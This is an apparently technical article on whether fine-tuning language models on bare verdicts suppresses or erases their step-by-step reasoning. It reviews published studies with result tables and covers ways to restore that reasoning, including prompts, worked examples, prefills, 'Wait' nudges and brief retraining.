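The AG News results show why the untuned model should also be run on the shifted test. Li and Debnath say that leaving out technology lowered Qwen's score by 50 points and leaving out world news lowered it by 8, compared with the version trained on all four topics. But the untuned model also scored lower on technology, at 65.0%. Measured against the untuned model, the losses are 23 and about 5 points. These still differ widely, so the loss on one held-out category doesn't reliably predict the loss on another.

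All these figures compare an untuned model that reasons with a fine-tuned one that doesn't, so they correspond to *R*₀ and *D*₁. An earlier round of the study gives some idea of *D*₀, because Li and Debnath closed the reasoning block to make the untuned models answer directly. This lowered accuracy on the banking queries by 7.3 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Gemma, so most of their accuracy there didn't depend on reasoning.

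Giving the untuned Gemma no room to reason lowered its score on competition mathematics by 45.7 points. This is close to the 50 points Gemma lost on MATH-500 after verdict-only training, which suggests that most of that loss came from answering without reasoning and much less from reduced mathematical ability. The two figures come from different rounds, so the match is only approximate. The same comparison isn't possible for Qwen on mathematics, because the untuned model refused to answer when it had no room to reason.

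### Older evidence on unrelated tasks

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024), an older experiment, comes closest to the full set of twelve scores. It studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models came out before reasoning blocks were common, so they reasoned only because the prompt asked for numbered steps. The study therefore measures only how well they reasoned on request, not whether they would have reasoned unprompted.

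They fine-tuned the models for two passes on answers alone. One version was trained on MedQA, a set of questions from the United States medical licensing exam, and another on CosmosQA, which tests common-sense understanding of short texts. (A version trained on GSM8K was given worked steps, so its results don't bear on verdict-only training.) They then tested each version on MedQA, CosmosQA, GSM8K and MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. For the version trained on MedQA, MedMCQA is the shifted test and GSM8K an unrelated one. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent.

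| Test | Mode | Untuned | Trained on MedQA | Trained on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | direct | 53.0 | 58.4 | 50.1 |
| | reasoning | 64.2 | 57.4 | 16.0 |
| MedMCQA | direct | 65.4 | 78.5 | 68.2 |
| | reasoning | 85.2 | 80.6 | 62.2 |
| CosmosQA | direct | 83.6 | 79.0 | 90.0 |
| | reasoning | 77.8 | 62.2 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | direct | 50.7 | 19.1 | 30.4 |
| | reasoning | 80.2 | 69.8 | 50.8 |

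Fine-tuning on MedQA raised the accuracy of the model's direct answers by 5.4 points on that exam and by 13.1 on MedMCQA. But prompting the untuned model to reason step by step produced higher accuracy than the fine-tuned model's direct answers, by 5.8 points on MedQA and 6.7 on MedMCQA.

Training on CosmosQA improved performance on that task by 6.4 points, though direct answers had already worked better than reasoning there before training. On MedQA, accuracy with reasoning fell from 64.2% to 16.0%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so many responses may have had no usable answer, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish that from bad medical reasoning.

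One sample, about a contact lens wearer with a painful eye, shows how reasoning can degrade while keeping its format. The fine-tuned Llama wrote many numbered steps, nearly all of which repeated that the patient had pain and blurry vision and needed immediate attention. The untuned model wrote more varied steps, but they were no more trustworthy. It described an ulcer in a photograph that the text did not include, argued for herpes simplex, and then chose the option for herpes zoster.

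The larger models lost less accuracy. After training on MedQA, GPT-3.5's GSM8K accuracy with reasoning fell from 74.8% to 60.4%, while GPT-4's fell from 94.6% to 93.4%. Lobo and colleagues suspect that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. But they fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service and Llama with their own adapter, so size was not the only difference.

Adapter size also affected the results. After training on CosmosQA, Llama's direct accuracy on GSM8K was 11.9%, 30.4% or 57.7%, depending on adapter size. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed between 50.8% and 53.4%. The direct score from a single adapter size would have been a poor estimate of the damage to unrelated tasks.

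Verdict-only training does not always make reasoning worse. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 193,000 short answers to questions about charts, documents, diagrams and photographs. Their baseline was the same model trained on only 450 examples, which taught it the formats for answering directly and with reasoning. Averaged over eight tests, training on the short answers raised direct accuracy from 65.5% to 71.1% and accuracy with reasoning from 62.7% to 65.6%.

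The effect on reasoning depended on the kind of question. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy with reasoning rose by 11 points, perhaps because the model had learned facts it could use in either mode. On ChartQA, which often requires calculation, it rose by only 0.6 points, and on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, it fell from 40.3% to 38.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on short answers does little to teach a model to reason. Their experiment was milder than verdict-only training usually is, because the format examples showed the model how to respond to a request for reasoning and the learning rate was a twentieth of Li and Debnath's.

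### When reasoning was not helping before the training

On some tasks, *R*₀ is lower than *D*₀, so the untuned model already does better without reasoning. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step prompting on nine models, without fine-tuning them. In CaseHOLD, a model reads part of a court opinion and picks which of five legal holdings fits a missing citation. Average accuracy fell from 53.7% with direct answers to 37.7% with reasoning. In ContractNLI, a model decides whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 65.5% with reasoning.

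Both averages hide large differences between models. On CaseHOLD, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 64.9% to 27.7%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 34.3% to 53.7%. Almost all the gain on ContractNLI came from three models whose direct answers had been comparatively poor or uneven. One of them, Nemotron-9B, rose from 10.1% to 54.4%, largely because its direct answers had often contained no valid label. GPT-4o-mini, already at 76.1%, gained one point. A strong model may therefore benefit little from reasoning on such a task, and so have little to lose, even when the average across models suggests otherwise.

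The scoring method may account for part of the drop on CaseHOLD. Vaddi allowed 512 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, so some responses may have stopped before reaching a verdict. When a response contained several valid labels, his software could count the first one as the answer, so a model that rejected option A before choosing C could be scored as having chosen A. Vaddi suggests that the models lost track of the multiple-choice format while reasoning, but his results can't distinguish this from a scoring error. Anyone comparing the two modes should require a marked final answer and read a sample of the responses scored as wrong.

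GPT-5.1 is another example, though it was scored differently. In Mendi and Bent's test of when to speak, its macro-F1 without fine-tuning was 0.436 when it answered directly and 0.288 with reasoning. Reasoning cut its miss rate from 31.2% to 18.8% but raised its interruption rate from 47.3% to 73.2%. If a fine-tuned model did worse with reasoning than without it on such a task, the fine-tuning might not be the cause. Restoring the reasoning could then give a reviewer something to examine, but it would probably not improve the verdicts.

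## Asking for reasoning with system prompts and worked examples

The easiest way to bring reasoning back is to ask for it. An operator can add an instruction to the message, write a system prompt that overrides the trained format, turn on the model's built-in reasoning mode, or show the model a few cases with the reasoning written out. Each takes more effort than the one before, but none changes the weights. These methods have mostly failed in published tests on the task the model was trained for, but they sometimes work well on other tasks.

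### An instruction to think first

The shop from the earlier example refunds faulty goods returned within 30 days. Its instruction might read:

> Before you decide, count the days between purchase and return and compare the result with the 30-day limit. Then write the verdict on its own line, as "Verdict: refund" or "Verdict: refuse".

In a successful response, the model counts 32 days for the headphones, notes that this is over the limit and then refuses. A failure can be harder to recognise than a bare "refuse". The model may write "refuse" first and explain it afterwards, which makes the explanation an answer-conditioned rationale. It may write that the item does not qualify and should be refused, without counting the days. Or it may count correctly but never reach a verdict that the shop's software can read. Asking for a specific step, here the day count, makes empty reasoning easy to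 spot, and the "Verdict:" marker lets the reader see what the model wrote before its answer.

The existing prompt may forbid reasoning. Mendi and Bent told their model to "Output exactly one token" and kept that line when they switched thinking on. An operator who adds "think first" to such a prompt gives the model two conflicting instructions, and the model has been trained to follow the old one. Deleting the old line is easy, but the model learned its verdicts with that line in place, so the operator needs to recheck its accuracy.

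Instructing a fine-tuned model to explain before giving its verdict can fail completely. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) examined "judges", which are models fine-tuned to assess other models' answers. Two of them, JudgeLM and PandaLM, have 7 billion parameters and decide which of two answers is better. JudgeLM's usual prompt asks for two scores on the first line and an explanation below, so its format is verdict-first rather than verdict-only. Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM to reverse this order and PandaLM to explain before judging, but both models kept their original formats.

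Asking the fine-tuned judges JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict barely changed their accuracy. JudgeLM went from 82.39% to 81.68% on its own test, and PandaLM from 68.97% to 68.03% on its own. The same kind of request raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, which had not been fine-tuned as a judge, from 72.57% to 75.24% on JudgeLM's test and from 64.36% to 69.97% on PandaLM's. If a request for reasoning leaves accuracy almost unchanged, the operator should read some responses, because the model may not have written any reasoning.

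Liang and colleagues' label-trained models often ignored such requests too. Their standard recipe used a single pass over most datasets, so this behaviour may not take much training to produce.

### Why a prompt may not be enough

The same prompt can work on one model and fail on another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *p* be the probability that a model skips its reasoning. The odds of skipping are *p*/(1 − *p*), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds. Suppose a prompt lowers the log-odds by 3, which divides the odds by about 20.

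| | Skipping before the prompt | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Skipping after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained model | 99% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Heavily trained model | 99.99% | 9.2 | 6.2 | 99.8% |

In 100 test cases, the lightly trained model would reason about 17 times, while the heavily trained one would probably not reason at all. An operator would conclude that the prompt did nothing for the second model, although it shifted both by the same amount. Without the prompt, the two models would have looked much alike because both almost always skip reasoning. The valid reasoning rate is therefore a poor measure of the habit's strength once the rate is close to zero. Further passes over the data can keep strengthening the habit after that point, because raising the probability of skipping still lowers the loss.

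Greedy decoding can hide a prompt's partial success because it always picks the most probable next token. An 83% chance of skipping the reasoning becomes a certainty, so even the lightly trained model appears unaffected by the prompt. Liang and colleagues and *GRADE*, the study of AI tutors, both used greedy decoding or its equivalent with their fine-tuned models, which is a sensible choice for getting stable verdicts.

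Sampling gives a fairer test. If the operator draws ten responses to a case, the lightly trained model has an 84% chance of reasoning in at least one of them, while the heavily trained model has a 2% chance. With an open model, the operator can also read the probabilities directly, such as the probability that the closing tag immediately follows the opening one. The operator can then compare prompts even when none of them produces visible reasoning.

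The illustration simplifies by treating a prompt's effect as fixed. Fine-tuning may also make a model less responsive to instructions, so a prompt's effect might fall from 3 units to 1. The effects of two prompts may not be additive, and the probability that the model skips reasoning will vary from case to case.

### A system prompt that overrides the trained format

A system prompt can address the conflict between the trained format and the request for reasoning, and settle it. The shop could write:

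> This replaces any earlier instruction about the format of your answer. A supervisor reviews every decision and cannot accept a verdict without reasons. First write down the two dates, the number of days between them and the rule that applies. Only then write the verdict.

The best results for this approach come from models that had not been fine-tuned on verdicts. In *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding requests such as "Please only provide the final answer" to problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, these requests cut the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B to 41.69% and that of Llama-3.3-70B to 47.00%. Tang and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the model to respond to such requests by apologising, explaining that a short reply would be unreliable, and working through the problem step by step. Accuracy rose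 to 95.38% for Qwen and 91.13% for Llama, close to the roughly 96% that both models scored without a request for brevity.

The system prompt helped less on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a verdict task. On a set of difficult reasoning questions with fixed options, Llama scored 86.76% without the request for brevity, 64.64% with it, and 75.04% with both the request and the system prompt. The system prompt therefore recovered less than half of the loss. Some responses began with the apology and then gave only an option letter. A check that only looks for text before the answer would count these as successes.

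The same wording could also affect the two models very differently. On a rewritten version of GSM8K, "Just tell me the result" lowered both models' scores to about 39%. "Answer directly, no thinking required" lowered Qwen's score to about the same level, but Llama still scored 86.96%. Several phrasings are therefore worth testing on a small set of cases. The best one is then worth confirming on fresh cases, because its lead over the others may be partly due to chance.

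These results show what a system prompt can do when the model still has the habit of reasoning step by step. Verdict-only fine-tuning trains brevity into the weights, but here the request for brevity was only a sentence in the prompt, which another sentence could cancel.

Mendi and Bent tried prompting on a model fine-tuned only on short verdicts, their classifier for deciding when to speak up in a conversation. With thinking on, it was already doing worse than the untuned model. They report in a single sentence that prompting and prefilling lowered its performance further and did not recover faithful reasoning. They do not give the prompts, the procedure or the scores in the paper or its appendices.

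This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it leaves several explanations open. The model may have kept skipping its reasoning, reasoned badly, or reasoned adequately but interrupted too often. Interrupting too often could have lowered its macro-F1, which on this task depends heavily on how often the model speaks. Prompted reasoning may also suit this task poorly regardless of fine-tuning. GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned, improved its macro-F1 by only 0.039 when it reasoned and still missed 93.8% of the opportunities to speak.

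Mendi and Bent also report that an untuned Llama-3.2-3B, without instruction training, followed the requested reasoning format only 24% of the time. An operator who sees 24% after fine-tuning might blame the fine-tuning unless they also test the untuned model with the same prompt.

### The model's own reasoning switch

Setting `enable_thinking` to true in the chat template turns on thinking in Qwen3 models. If this works, the shop's model writes the day count in its reasoning block and then gives the verdict. Otherwise, the block is missing or empty, or contains only the word "refuse".

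A model's thinking and non-thinking modes can overlap even before a customer fine-tunes it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that open models still wrote reflection words such as "wait" with thinking turned off. After fine-tuning on verdicts, a model can also stop reasoning with thinking turned on, as the medical coding models of Lenz and colleagues did.

*GRADE* combined the switch with an instruction. The new prompt for judging whether a tutor had noticed a pupil's mistake told the model to think step by step, first identifying the mistake and then examining the tutor's reply. The model still had to end with a fixed verdict line. With both changes, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B did much worse on all four qualities it had learned to judge.

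| F1 score of Qwen3-14B | Untuned, thinking off | Untuned, thinking on | Fine-tuned, thinking off | Fine-tuned, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Locates the mistake | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Gives guidance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gives a next step | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The untuned model's score fell by more than 0.02 on only one of the four, so the prompt alone does not explain the collapse. But it may have influenced how the fine-tuned model failed. The new prompt began by directing attention to the pupil's work, and the fine-tuned model solved the pupils' mathematics problems instead of judging the tutor. The switch and the prompt changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

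The researchers later added 1,000 synthetic examples of the rarer labels to the training data. With thinking on, the score for noticing the mistake returned to 0.72, and every response contained a readable verdict. They do not report whether the reasoning block contained any text. The models trained on this larger dataset scored 0.70 with thinking off, so the score may have recovered because the models went back to answering directly, not because they were reasoning again.

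### Worked examples

Demonstrations show the model what to do instead of describing it. The shop might place these in its prompt:

> A kettle bought on 2 May came back faulty on 20 May. That is 18 days, which is within the 30-day limit. Verdict: refund.
>
> A lamp bought on 10 June came back faulty on 15 July. That is 35 days, which is over the limit. Verdict: refuse.

The set has one example for each verdict, so it favours neither. The shop could add an example of headphones returned after 12 days and refunded, because its model has learned to associate headphones with refusal. If the examples work, the model counts the days in the new case. If they fail, it may print only a verdict, copy "35 days" from the lamp example or repeat the verdict of the last example.

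Two mistakes can leave worked examples without any reasoning. The first is taking them from the fine-tuning data, which contains only short verdicts and would show the model more of the same. The second is entering them as earlier turns of the conversation, since some chat templates delete reasoning blocks from past turns. Printing the full prompt as the model receives it will show whether the reasoning is still there.

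Huang and colleagues gave their judges two to four random demonstrations from the training set. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.39% to 68.57% on its own test set and from 68.17% to 41.14% on PandaLM's. PandaLM's accuracy barely changed on either. The appendix includes the prompts that ask for an explanation first, but no template for the demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether the demonstrations contained reasoning. If the demonstrations followed JudgeLM's usual format, any explanation came after the scores.

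Fine-tuning may not fully explain JudgeLM's losses. Huang and colleagues write that both prompting strategies helped the closed models, but in their results GPT-4 fell from 75.78% to 64.86% on PandaLM's test when given demonstrations, a loss of 10.9 points compared with JudgeLM's 27.0. The demonstrations may have been poor or distracting for any model, and they may have hurt JudgeLM more because it was fine-tuned on only one case at a time.

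There appears to be no published test of examples with worked reasoning on a model fine-tuned only on verdicts. Such a test should also include the same examples with the reasoning removed. The extra cases or the longer prompt could change the verdicts on their own, so only a difference between the results of the two sets can be credited to the reasoning.

### Judges as task-specific classifiers

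Huang and colleagues argue that their results arose because fine-tuning on one task with one prompt template had turned each judge into a task-specific classifier, overfitted to its training data. To support this, they trained three new models on the same data as the original judges. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a layer that can only classify. The third was DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size.

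They scored 82.44%, 82.16% and 81.30% on JudgeLM's test, so the ability to write text had added almost nothing. Their verdicts also agreed with one another much more closely than with GPT-4's.

This is good evidence that the task can be learned without reasoning, but weaker evidence that the judges had lost the ability to reason, because a model that could still reason but didn't would produce the same scores. The agreement between the three is also expected, since they were trained on the same labels.

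The claim that the judges had stopped understanding instructions has a similar limit. When Huang and colleagues asked two other judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, to assess factual accuracy in particular, the judges' scores on question answering changed by only a point or so. But a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 71.77% to 86.88%, so Auto-J was still responding to at least some changes in its prompt.

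Later work adds evidence that fine-tuned judges depend on familiar inputs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step where it went wrong. In one dataset, the method used to plant the errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Judges fine-tuned on that dataset's labels scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without changing the error, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judges lost 31 and 36 points, and the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judges lost 98 and 99. Judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9.

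If a verdict depends on a cue of this kind, a prompt for reasoning can at best produce an argument about the error, not an account of how the model found it. The added text may also disturb the cue and reduce accuracy.

Training on explanations does not fully remove this dependence. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters on verdicts with a teacher model's reasoning. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge did worse when the answers came from newer, stronger models than those in its training data. All of them also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen. A verdict-tuned model may therefore still struggle with unfamiliar input even if a prompt restores its reasoning.

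### Asking in a way the training did not cover

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) propose in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a language model first infers its task from the prompt, then applies the matching ability. On this account, fine-tuning biases the inference towards the new task, so the model treats similar prompts as that task too, and its older abilities survive but go largely unused. A prompt should be able to draw on them if it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still requires the same ability. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, the researchers translated prompts into other languages. This restored some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt that models had lost in instruction tuning, and some of the reasoning ability they had lost in fine-tuning on code.

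In the log-odds illustration, such a prompt would lower the starting figure. A model that skips its reasoning on 99.99% of ordinary refund cases may skip it far less often on a question that doesn't look like one.

That work used models that had not been trained on bare verdicts. Lobo and colleagues did train a Llama model on bare answers to medical questions, and its scores, given above, are consistent with the account. Asking for numbered steps no longer helped it on medical questions but still helped a great deal on grade-school mathematics. However, the reasoning their fine-tuned Llama models wrote on request was often poor.

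The shop could use this by asking for the reasoning and the verdict in separate requests. It would first ask the model only how many days lie between 3 March and 4 April, a question that looks nothing like a refund case. It would then give the model the answer, 32, along with the rule, and ask for the verdict. The record would then contain a real calculation, although the model might still base its verdict on the headphones rather than the day count.

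A prompt that departs from the training format may recover the reasoning but make the verdicts less accurate, because the model learned its verdicts in that format too. Accuracy can fall sharply when the input changes, as it did for JudgeLM and for Xu and Gao's judges, so accuracy on ordinary cases has to be measured again with every new layout.

### Giving the cases to the untuned model

When a fine-tuned model does not reason, its training data can still serve as examples for the untuned model. Liang and colleagues tried this in their work on predicting outcomes from tables. For each new case, they retrieved similar past cases, added summary statistics for the whole dataset and asked an untuned model to explain its reasoning before predicting. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on labels alone, in which the models gave no reasons. Higher scores are better.

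| | Occupation from a dating profile: untuned with cases | Occupation: fine-tuned on labels | Loan default: untuned with cases | Loan default: fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 53.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.5 | 51.3 | 17.8 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 51.1 | 58.7 | 18.8 | 28.1 |

For Qwen, the untuned model did at least as well as the fine-tuned one on both tasks and also produced written reasons. Gemma did clearly better with fine-tuning, as did Llama on loans. The retrieved cases also make every request longer for as long as the system runs. On the dating profiles, Qwen's average prompt grew from 366 tokens to 6,342.

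## Starting the reasoning for the model, and retraining it briefly

A model can fail to reason when asked, as the fine-tuned judges did. The operator can instead write the opening of the reasoning block, called a prefill, and have the model continue from there. If the model then stops early or reasons badly, a few updates of further training may still restore its reasoning.

### What a prefill settles

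For the headphones returned after 32 days, the shop's software formats the case with the chat template, which ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. The software then adds the tag that opens the reasoning block, and perhaps some first words, such as "First, count the days". The model continues from there, predicting each token from all the text so far, until it ends its turn.

With an open model, the operator can add the prefill to the formatted prompt. A hosted service that allows prefilling may accept it as a final, unfinished message in the assistant's role. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method with Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models. In some tests, the researchers began a chain of thought inside the block and stopped mid-sentence so that the model would continue it. They wrote these openings to favour a chosen position. An operator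 who wants the model's own verdict must avoid openings like "The return was late, so", which would largely decide the refund.

Neutral first words are worth adding after the opening reasoning tag, because a model trained on empty reasoning blocks has learned to close the block right after that tag. ThinkPack, the software library that Twist and colleagues wrote for their experiments, can add a phrase such as "Let me break this down step by step."

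The software that reads the response may need changing too. The model returns only its continuation, which lacks the opening tag, so a program that expects both tags may record good reasoning as missing.

After the prefill, the model still chooses at every token whether to go on. Let *h*ₜ be the probability that it stops at token *t*, having got that far, either by closing the block or by ending its turn. The probability that the reasoning lasts longer than *n* tokens is

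∏ₜ₌₁ⁿ (1 − *h*ₜ)

If the stopping probability *h* were 1% at every token, 37% of responses would get past 100 tokens and almost none past 1,000. If it were 0.1%, 90% would get past 100 tokens and 37% past 1,000. A small rise in *h* can therefore cut off long reasoning while leaving its first sentence intact.

Olmo-3-7B's template in effect adds a prefill to every response, but how often the model finished its reasoning still varied by task. In tests by Twist and colleagues, one version left more than half of its reasoning blocks unfinished on grade-school mathematics, but did so on fewer than 3% of programming tasks.

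A prefill can also prevent reasoning. Lei and colleagues started responses with "The answer is" and an open answer box, so that the model had to answer first. Accuracy fell least on yes/no questions and most on open-ended ones. This method is useful for getting direct answers from an untuned model that would otherwise reason first. Any explanation the model adds afterwards is an answer-conditioned rationale.

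### Opening the block after training on bare answers

Sheikh measured how much a model can still do once its reasoning block is open. He first tested Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 221 competition mathematics problems, with four responses to each and up to 16,384 tokens per response. With the block opened, it solved 94.7%. He then trained copies of the model on its own correct solutions to other problems. These taught it no new mathematics, so any later difference between the copies had to come from how he presented the solutions.

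One copy was trained on 4,480 solutions once each. The other, which he calls the drilled model, was trained on 579 of them about eight times each. Both received 140 updates of 32 examples, and both still solved about 95% of the test problems. Published recipes use similar repetition. To teach reasoning, s1 and LIMO train on a thousand solutions or fewer, repeated 5 and 15 times respectively. Someone who fine-tunes a released reasoning model may therefore be starting from a drilled one without knowing it.

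Sheikh next trained the models on bare answers to unrelated puzzles, such as finding a program of modular arithmetic instructions that turns one number into another. This answer-only stage lasted 20 updates, or 640 examples, at three times the earlier learning rate. In a separate stress test, he instead trained the same starting models on everyday instructions for 20 updates. The table shows forced accuracy on the mathematics problems, in per cent.

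| Qwen3.5-9B | Before | After bare answers | After instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 94.7 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 22.5 | 59.3 |

Opening the reasoning block was enough for the base and once-trained models, but not for the drilled model. The drilled model's median response after training on bare answers was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. A 0.7% chance of stopping at each token would produce a median that short. Nearly all of the drilled model's responses ended inside the block, and 40% contained no answer in the required box. Counting correct final numbers outside the box raises its score to 32.2%, so strict scoring explains only a small part of the loss.

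Sheikh traces the damage to repeated texts, since a model that saw the same 579 problems with a new solution each time was not damaged. Accuracy before the later training did not predict the damage, but the drilled model assigned the base model's solutions about 10% lower probability per token than the base model did, while the once-trained model hardly differed from the base. Most of this change came from the drilled model assigning even higher probability to tokens that the base already favored. The change alone doesn't seem to explain the damage, because another model that Sheikh trained without repeated texts moved three quarters as far from the base and was not damaged by either stage.

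Across four sets of drilled solutions, the drilled model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained model on the instruction test. After a more realistic round of training, one pass over 8,544 instructions at the original learning rate, the drilled model scored 86.0% and the once-trained model scored 94.8%.

Models that were never drilled can also lose forced accuracy. On the larger Qwen3.5-35B, the instruction test cut the base model's score from 96.0% to 48.1%, although the answer-only stage left it at 93.7%.

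### What free accuracy hides

After the instruction test, none of the 9B models that Sheikh checked opened its reasoning block unaided. Their free accuracy was between 22.4% and 33.5%, with the drilled and once-trained models only 9.7 points apart. When the block was opened for them, those two were 35.4 points apart, so free accuracy alone would have hidden most of the difference in what they could still do. Judged only by forced accuracy, the once-trained model would have seemed unaffected, although it had stopped opening its block.

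The once-trained model kept more of its habit of working through mathematics after the answer-only stage. Its free accuracy was still 74.2%, partly because it often reasoned in plain text without a reasoning block.

Sheikh also tested three models that he had not drilled, using a second task, an arithmetic search puzzle. They quickly lost the habit of reasoning first. After four or five updates on bare answers, or about 130 to 160 examples, half of their sampled responses went straight to an answer. When he opened the reasoning block for them, the same models still solved 73% to 76% of the puzzles after 20 updates, compared with about 78% before the training.

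### Adding "Wait"

To make the model continue when it stopped too soon, Sheikh removed the end-of-turn marker and added the word "Wait" whenever a response ended before 1,024 tokens or without a boxed answer, up to eight times. The drilled model had lost more points than the once-trained model, and adding "Wait" recovered 41% of this extra loss after instruction tuning, but only 6.5% after training on bare answers.

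Adding nudges after its bare answers made the drilled model write far more but solve only slightly more problems. Sheikh continued 91% of its responses. These had a median length of 6,688 tokens, and nearly half hit the token limit, but overall accuracy rose only from 22.5% to 26.1%. Accuracy rose further, to 37.6%, when Sheikh continued only the responses that had no boxed answer.

Nudging can also harm a model that reasons well. After the answer-only stage, the first rule lowered the base model's accuracy from 91.7% to 82.5%, while with the sparing rule it was 92.3%. Someone who tries nudging on a verdict model should therefore start with the responses that contain no readable verdict.

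### A few updates of reasoning training

Retraining worked much better than starting the reasoning for the model. Sheikh trained the damaged models further on the base model's correct solutions to new problems, at the original, lower learning rate. Each update used 32 examples, so five updates used 160.

He also tried 640 examples that taught the format of reasoning with almost no mathematics. In each, the base model responded to a chat prompt by opening the block, reasoning, closing the block and answering. The prompts came mostly from non-mathematical sources, and only about 1% were mathematics word problems. The table shows the drilled model's forced accuracy, in per cent.

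| Drilled model | Bare answers | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 22.5 | 59.3 |
| With "Wait" | 26.1 | 71.7 |
| 1 update of reasoning training | 51.0 | 84.7 |
| 2 updates | 79.5 | 90.3 |
| 5 updates | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 20 updates | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| 20 updates on format only | 92.3 | 94.0 |

Sheikh expressed the recovery after *k* updates as the share of the gap to the once-trained model that had closed:

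*R*ₖ = (*a*ₖ − *a*₀) / (*a*_ref − *a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the damaged model's accuracy, *a*ₖ is its accuracy after *k* updates, and *a*_ref is the once-trained model's accuracy after the same later stage. For the model damaged by bare answers, *R*₅ is (92.8 − 22.5) / (94.8 − 22.5), or 0.97, which means five updates closed 97% of the gap between *a*₀ and *a*_ref. Twenty updates on format alone also closed 97%.

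Another model, drilled on solutions written by the larger gpt-oss-120b, fell to 1.1% after training on the bare answers and returned to 91.5% after five updates of retraining. The same retraining changed the once-trained model's score by at most 0.6 points, so it did not simply raise every model's score.

These are all forced scores, so they show that the ability came back but not whether the models would open the block unaided. An earlier measurement suggests that they might, since 20 updates on worked solutions raised the base model's free accuracy from 74.7% to 95.0%.

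### Suppressed or erased

The speed of relearning is a test of whether an ability was suppressed or erased. Sheikh had decided in advance that closing three quarters of the gap within five updates would count as suppression. A model that can't do competition mathematics probably couldn't learn it from 160 examples. But Sheikh notes that training on mathematics could still be teaching the model some mathematics. The format-only result is better evidence because those examples contained almost no mathematics.

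For contrast, he taught the same base model a procedure it lacked, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. Training on 4,480 worked solutions over 140 updates raised its accuracy from 0.2% to 66.3%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

In that experiment, the instruction stress test wiped out the new skill, leaving accuracy below 0.5% however Sheikh had presented the solutions. He doesn't report trying to restore it. An organisation that has recently taught a model its own method of reasoning may find that method harder to restore than reasoning the model had all along.

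Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier explored the idea that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they studied small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. One model had learned to count the letter "a" in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count "b". Some of the training data always had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. They call such a small adjustment on top of an existing ability a wrapper. When they had fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting.

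Jain and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned models on their original task and compared them with a model that had never learned it. The fine-tuned models recovered in 100 to 1,000 updates when the old ability was fully useful for the fine-tuning task, and in about 3,000 when it was only a shortcut. The comparison model needed 4,500 updates to learn the original task.

They then tried this on small language models that wrote children's stories, after fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. Before retraining, two of these models included a twist in 12% of their stories, the same share as a comparison model that had never seen twists. After 30 updates of retraining, the two reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the comparison model. Because the comparison model had no earlier ability to recover, its increase suggests that part of the increase in the other two may have been new learning.

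Wrappers are a plausible explanation for Sheikh's results. A prefill or a "Wait" changes the text the model reads but leaves the wrapper in its weights, whereas even a few weight updates can start to remove it. Sheikh cites the research on wrappers as a parallel but did not look for them in his own models.

### How far this carries over to verdict models

Sheikh's answer-only stage resembles verdict-only fine-tuning, but it was short. The table compares its size with two longer studies.

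| | Updates | Examples per update | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh, bare answers | 20 | 32 | 0.0003 |
| Twist and colleagues, chemistry | about 2,000 | 4 | 0.00001 |
| Mendi and Bent, when to speak | not stated | 32 | 0.0001 |

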